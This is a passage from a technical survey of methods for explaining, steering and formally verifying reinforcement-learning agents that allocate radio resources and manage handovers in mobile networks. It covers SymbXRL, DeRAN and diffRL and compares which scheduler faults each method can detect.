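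*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) combines attributions with testing in a similar way. Metamorphic testing checks how an output changes when an input changes, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either input. This suits allocation models because an engineer may not know how many blocks a slice should get, but can still say that the number should not fall when the slice's queue grows.

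### Logical descriptions of an agent's behaviour

*SYMBXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) describes the behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents in mobile networks with logical terms. The paper's software, SymbXRL, translates each reading into a direction of change and a quartile. For example, inc(users, Q4) means that the number of users increased and is now in the top quarter of the values seen so far. The software counts how often terms occur together, then draws a knowledge graph in which each node is a kind of action and each arrow shows how often one kind follows another.

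They tested it on two kinds of agent. One divides up to 50 resource blocks among three slices and chooses a scheduling rule for each. The other decides which of seven users a large antenna array should serve at the same time.

Duttagupta and colleagues trained one version of the slicing agent with a reward that favoured broadband traffic and another with a reward that favoured urgent traffic. SymbXRL showed that the second version kept the urgent slice's queue only slightly shorter than the first did. The researchers concluded that changing the reward weights was not enough to tune the agent. Attributions for single decisions would not reveal this fault, because it concerns the results of many decisions. But an engineer could probably have found it without SymbXRL, by comparing average queue lengths.

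SymbXRL can also steer an agent. When the agent chooses an action, SymbXRL looks for a better-rewarded action that the agent took earlier in a similar state, and uses it instead. For the antenna agent, this raised the median total reward by 11.76%, compared with 0.07% for Metis, an older method based on decision trees. Steering also let an agent trained for 68 episodes match one trained for 205, which saved 13 hours and 41 minutes of training.

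In another test, the researchers banned the agent from serving user 6 for about 500 steps. Simply removing this user from the agent's choices lowered the total reward. When SymbXRL instead chose earlier actions that left out user 6, the reward rose above that of the unrestricted agent.

These gains are good evidence that the agent had already found better actions than the ones it was choosing, but weaker evidence that the logical descriptions explain its choices, since any good way of matching similar states might produce them. Steering also doesn't repair the agent, which would make the same mistakes without it.

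SymbXRL could help find one of the small scheduler's faults, the stuck channel reading, because the reading would appear as constant at every step. It could distinguish OR from AND only if the record included users who met exactly one condition. It could easily miss a leaked identifier, because its terms for the antenna agent describe groups of users instead of individuals.

The main drawback is that someone has to choose the terms for each use. These terms also lose detail. For the slicing agent, each category covers a tenth of the available blocks, so allocations of 11 and 14 blocks look the same. But the coarser terms keep the graph small. Duttagupta and colleagues calculate that it needs at most 180 nodes for this agent, compared with 31,752 for EXPLORA, an earlier tool that uses the original numbers.

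### Replacing the network with formulas and rules

Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace the agent's network with something people can read. Their system, DeRAN, is for Open RAN, a type of mobile network whose standard interfaces let operators run their own control software. It works in three stages:

1. Experts name a few concepts, such as "target cell load", and list the measurements that each may use. Small neural networks learn to compute each concept as a number from 0 to 1.
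2. Software searches for a formula or a set of rules that uses these concepts to imitate the original agent, called the teacher.
3. A "shield" corrects allocations that break fixed limits. If another small network predicts poor service, the shield substitutes a past action that worked well in similar conditions.

For dividing blocks among slices, DeRAN found this formula for the broadband slice's score:

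log(1 + D) + 1.32·C + 0.62·D·C − 1.86·L − 0.45·U

Here D is demand for broadband, C is channel quality, L is the load on the slices, and U is the stress on urgent traffic. The term 0.62·D·C is an interaction. Raising channel quality from 0 to 1 adds 1.32 to the score when there is no demand, and 1.94 when demand is at its maximum. An attribution for one decision would combine these effects into a single number.

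A second task was deciding when a phone should switch to a neighbouring cell. DeRAN produced a short list of rules, which the software checks in order:

- Switch if the new cell's signal exceeds the current cell's by more than 0.12 and the new cell's load is below 0.47.
- Switch if the current signal is below 0.32 and the new signal is above 0.58.
- Switch if service degradation is above 0.50, the new signal is above 0.63, and the new cell's load is below 0.42.
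- Otherwise, stay.

An engineer can examine these rules without running them. The rule for a weak current signal applies only when the signals differ by more than 0.26. If the new cell's load is below 0.47, the first rule in the list already makes the phone switch, so the weak-signal rule matters only when the new cell is fairly busy. Because the weak-signal rule has no upper limit on load, it can move a phone with a failing connection to a completely full cell. The engineer might want this behavior or might consider it a fault, but could not discover it from feature scores.

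Lu and colleagues tested DeRAN on an indoor 5G network with 14 smartphones. It earned 78% of the teacher's reward for dividing blocks and 87% for switching cells. A small neural network that used the same concepts earned 87% on both tasks, so making the policy readable lowered the reward by about 9 percentage points for dividing blocks, where DeRAN uses formulas, and by almost nothing for switching cells, where it uses rules.

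The shield has a large effect on the results for dividing blocks:

| Policy | Reward, relative to teacher | Throughput below target | Delay above target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| DeRAN | 78.2% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| DeRAN without the shield | 62.2% | 17.6% | 15.8% |

With the shield, DeRAN missed its service targets less often than the teacher did, but without it, DeRAN missed them far more often. The formulas alone therefore leave out an important part of the system's behaviour, including when the shield replaces an action. The networks that compute the concepts and predict poor service are also opaque.

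Lu and colleagues use Integrated Gradients to check whether each concept depends on suitable measurements. For example, a good channel should lower the stress on urgent traffic. This is a sensible use of attributions because each check is limited to a narrow question about one concept. However, DeRAN's design prevents unlisted measurements from influencing a concept, so the absence of such influence is not a finding.

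Because of this restriction, DeRAN's rules cannot use the user identifier if no expert lists it. They therefore won't copy a teacher that uses the identifier to favour a test phone, but an engineer also can't learn from them that the teacher uses it. The rules could reveal an OR where the operator wanted AND, provided the teacher's record includes states where the two give different results. Since the copy is imperfect, an engineer should run the teacher on the same states to confirm the fault before fixing it. Lu and colleagues did not plant faults in the teacher, so it is unclear how often the rules would expose them.

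### Proving properties of a slice allocator

Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) check the original network directly in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*. Their tool, diffRL, uses the same kind of solvers that find sufficient reasons, but it checks a whole range of states at once instead of starting from one decision.

The tool makes two copies of the network. One copy receives any state x in the allowed range, and the other receives x + s, where s is a small change. A property says how much the chosen actions, π(x) and π(x + s), may differ:

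f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

The function f measures the difference, and d is the tolerance. For example, f can be the size of the difference, or only its increase. The solver looks for a counterexample, which here is a state and a change that violate the property.

A network that chooses the highest-scoring action is hard for solvers to handle because that action isn't known in advance. DiffRL therefore makes a separate query for each forbidden pair of actions. If an agent has 15 allocation levels and an increase of 8 or more is forbidden, there are 7 + 6 + … + 1 = 28 such pairs. The property holds only if all 28 are impossible.

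One of the agents they tested was CMARS, which assigns resource blocks to a network slice. It tries to use as few blocks as possible while meeting the slice's service targets. Its 19 inputs include channel quality, recent failures to meet the targets, and demand from other slices. Zangooei and colleagues checked versions with 15 or 30 allocation levels and two or three layers of 32 units. They tested three properties:

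- *Contention:* more demand from other slices should not greatly increase this slice's allocation.
- *Channel compensation:* a worse channel should not greatly reduce the allocation.
- *Robustness:* a small change in the inputs should not greatly change the allocation in either direction.

The solvers found violations of all three. The most striking came from a version with 30 levels, in a state with little traffic and no recent service failures. Changing the inputs by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the allocation from 3 blocks to 29. A measurement error could easily be larger than that change.

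In a version with 15 levels, changing the inputs by at most 0.01 each reduced the allocation from 9 blocks to 1. The network's score for 9 blocks fell from 0.705 to −0.018, so the absolute values of that score's derivatives must add up to at least 72 somewhere between the two states. A gradient computed there would have been alarmingly large, but an engineer would have had to know where to compute it. Gradients can also miss such a jump entirely. If two very different allocations have almost equal scores, a tiny change in the inputs can switch between them even when all the derivatives are small.

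These proofs cover states that may be missing from any log, which is their main advantage over feature scores, SymbXRL and DeRAN. However, the properties in the CMARS tests were quite permissive, because they limited the change in channel quality to 0.01 and allowed the allocation to move up to 7 levels in the wrong direction. A policy could steadily reduce its allocation from 14 blocks to 0 as the channel worsened from 1 to 0 and still pass the test for channel compensation, since each small change would reduce the allocation by at most one block. To rule out such a policy, an engineer would need to allow larger changes in the channel or set a much smaller tolerance.

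The choice of property also determines which faults a proof can find. Checking that a longer queue or a better channel never lowers the score would expose XOR but not an OR in place of AND, because AND and OR both satisfy this property. To catch the OR, the engineer could require that no user with a poor channel gets a block. To catch a leaked identifier, the engineer could require that changing only the identifier never changes the allocation. A proof about the network cannot reveal a stuck reading, because it covers how the network would respond to each possible value, not which values arrive.

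Checking these properties can take a lot of computing time. Zangooei and colleagues gave each query up to 10 minutes. The robustness property for 30 levels needs 210 queries, so one solver could take up to 35 hours if it ran them one after another. One of their three solvers, Gurobi, resolved every query for the two-layer networks but ran out of time on some of the three-layer ones. Using smaller networks can reduce the number of unresolved queries. For an agent that chooses the quality of streamed video, reducing each layer from 128 units to 64 left about 45% fewer queries unresolved, with almost the same reward.

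The video agent also shows why engineers should retest after a repair. Although the agent generally improved with further training, some properties that the solvers had proved earlier were no longer true.

Zangooei and colleagues suggest using gradients to find properties worth checking. If a feature's gradient is consistently positive or negative over recorded states, software could propose that the agent always responds in that direction, and a solver could test this. This would be a good use of raw explanations, because the solver would check states the gradients did not cover. But an engineer would still have to decide whether the direction is right. If a scheduler has learned to give fewer blocks to users with longer queues, its gradients will suggest that property, and the solver may prove it.
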